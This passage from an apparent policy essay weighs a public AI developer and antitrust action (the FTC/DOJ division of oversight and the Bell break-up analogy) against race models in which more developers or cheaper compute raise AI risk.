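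This arrangement depends on whether safety methods that work on the public developer's models also work on more advanced private ones, and whether companies adopt them. The case for it would weaken if companies ignored free methods that slowed their products, or if the public developer began cutting its own tests to keep up. Public money might then be better spent on access to private models than on training new ones.

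### Using antitrust law to increase competition

In June 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department divided antitrust oversight of AI. The FTC took the large software companies and the Justice Department took a large chipmaker, according to Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Divide Responsibility Over AI Antitrust Oversight*. Jonathan Kanter, who then led the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought AI might be at "the high-water mark of competition, not the floor", and wanted to act before a few companies gained lasting control of the market.

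The Bell break-up is the best evidence that splitting AI developers could speed up innovation, since patenting in Bell's technologies grew faster after AT&T agreed to the break-up. But Bell controlled its customers' access to the network, while frontier AI developers already compete for customers who can switch within days. Splitting one of these developers in two would also leave each successor with half the compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, each successor would work at about 71 percent of the original company's speed. Progress at the frontier could slow at first, even as competition increased.

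In most race models, including Gan's, adding developers makes AI more dangerous. Each new developer would also need to protect its own AI models from theft. But having more developers would make it harder for any one company or government to control the most advanced systems, which is the main benefit that a single project would give up.

Antitrust authorities could target chips and cloud computing without creating more frontier developers. For example, they could stop a cloud company from giving its own AI models better terms than it gives a competitor that rents its computers. This would make it harder for one company to control the whole supply chain. But it could also make compute cheaper, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources make a crowded race more dangerous.

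The case for antitrust action depends on whether dominant companies are holding back better products and whether any extra speed is worth the added risk. Antitrust action would achieve little if smaller developers could already get compute on fair terms. It would be a more serious warning if safety tests became shorter after new developers entered the market. Timing is also a problem, because the second Bell case took almost ten years from the government's lawsuit to the break-up, while the lead in AI can change within weeks.
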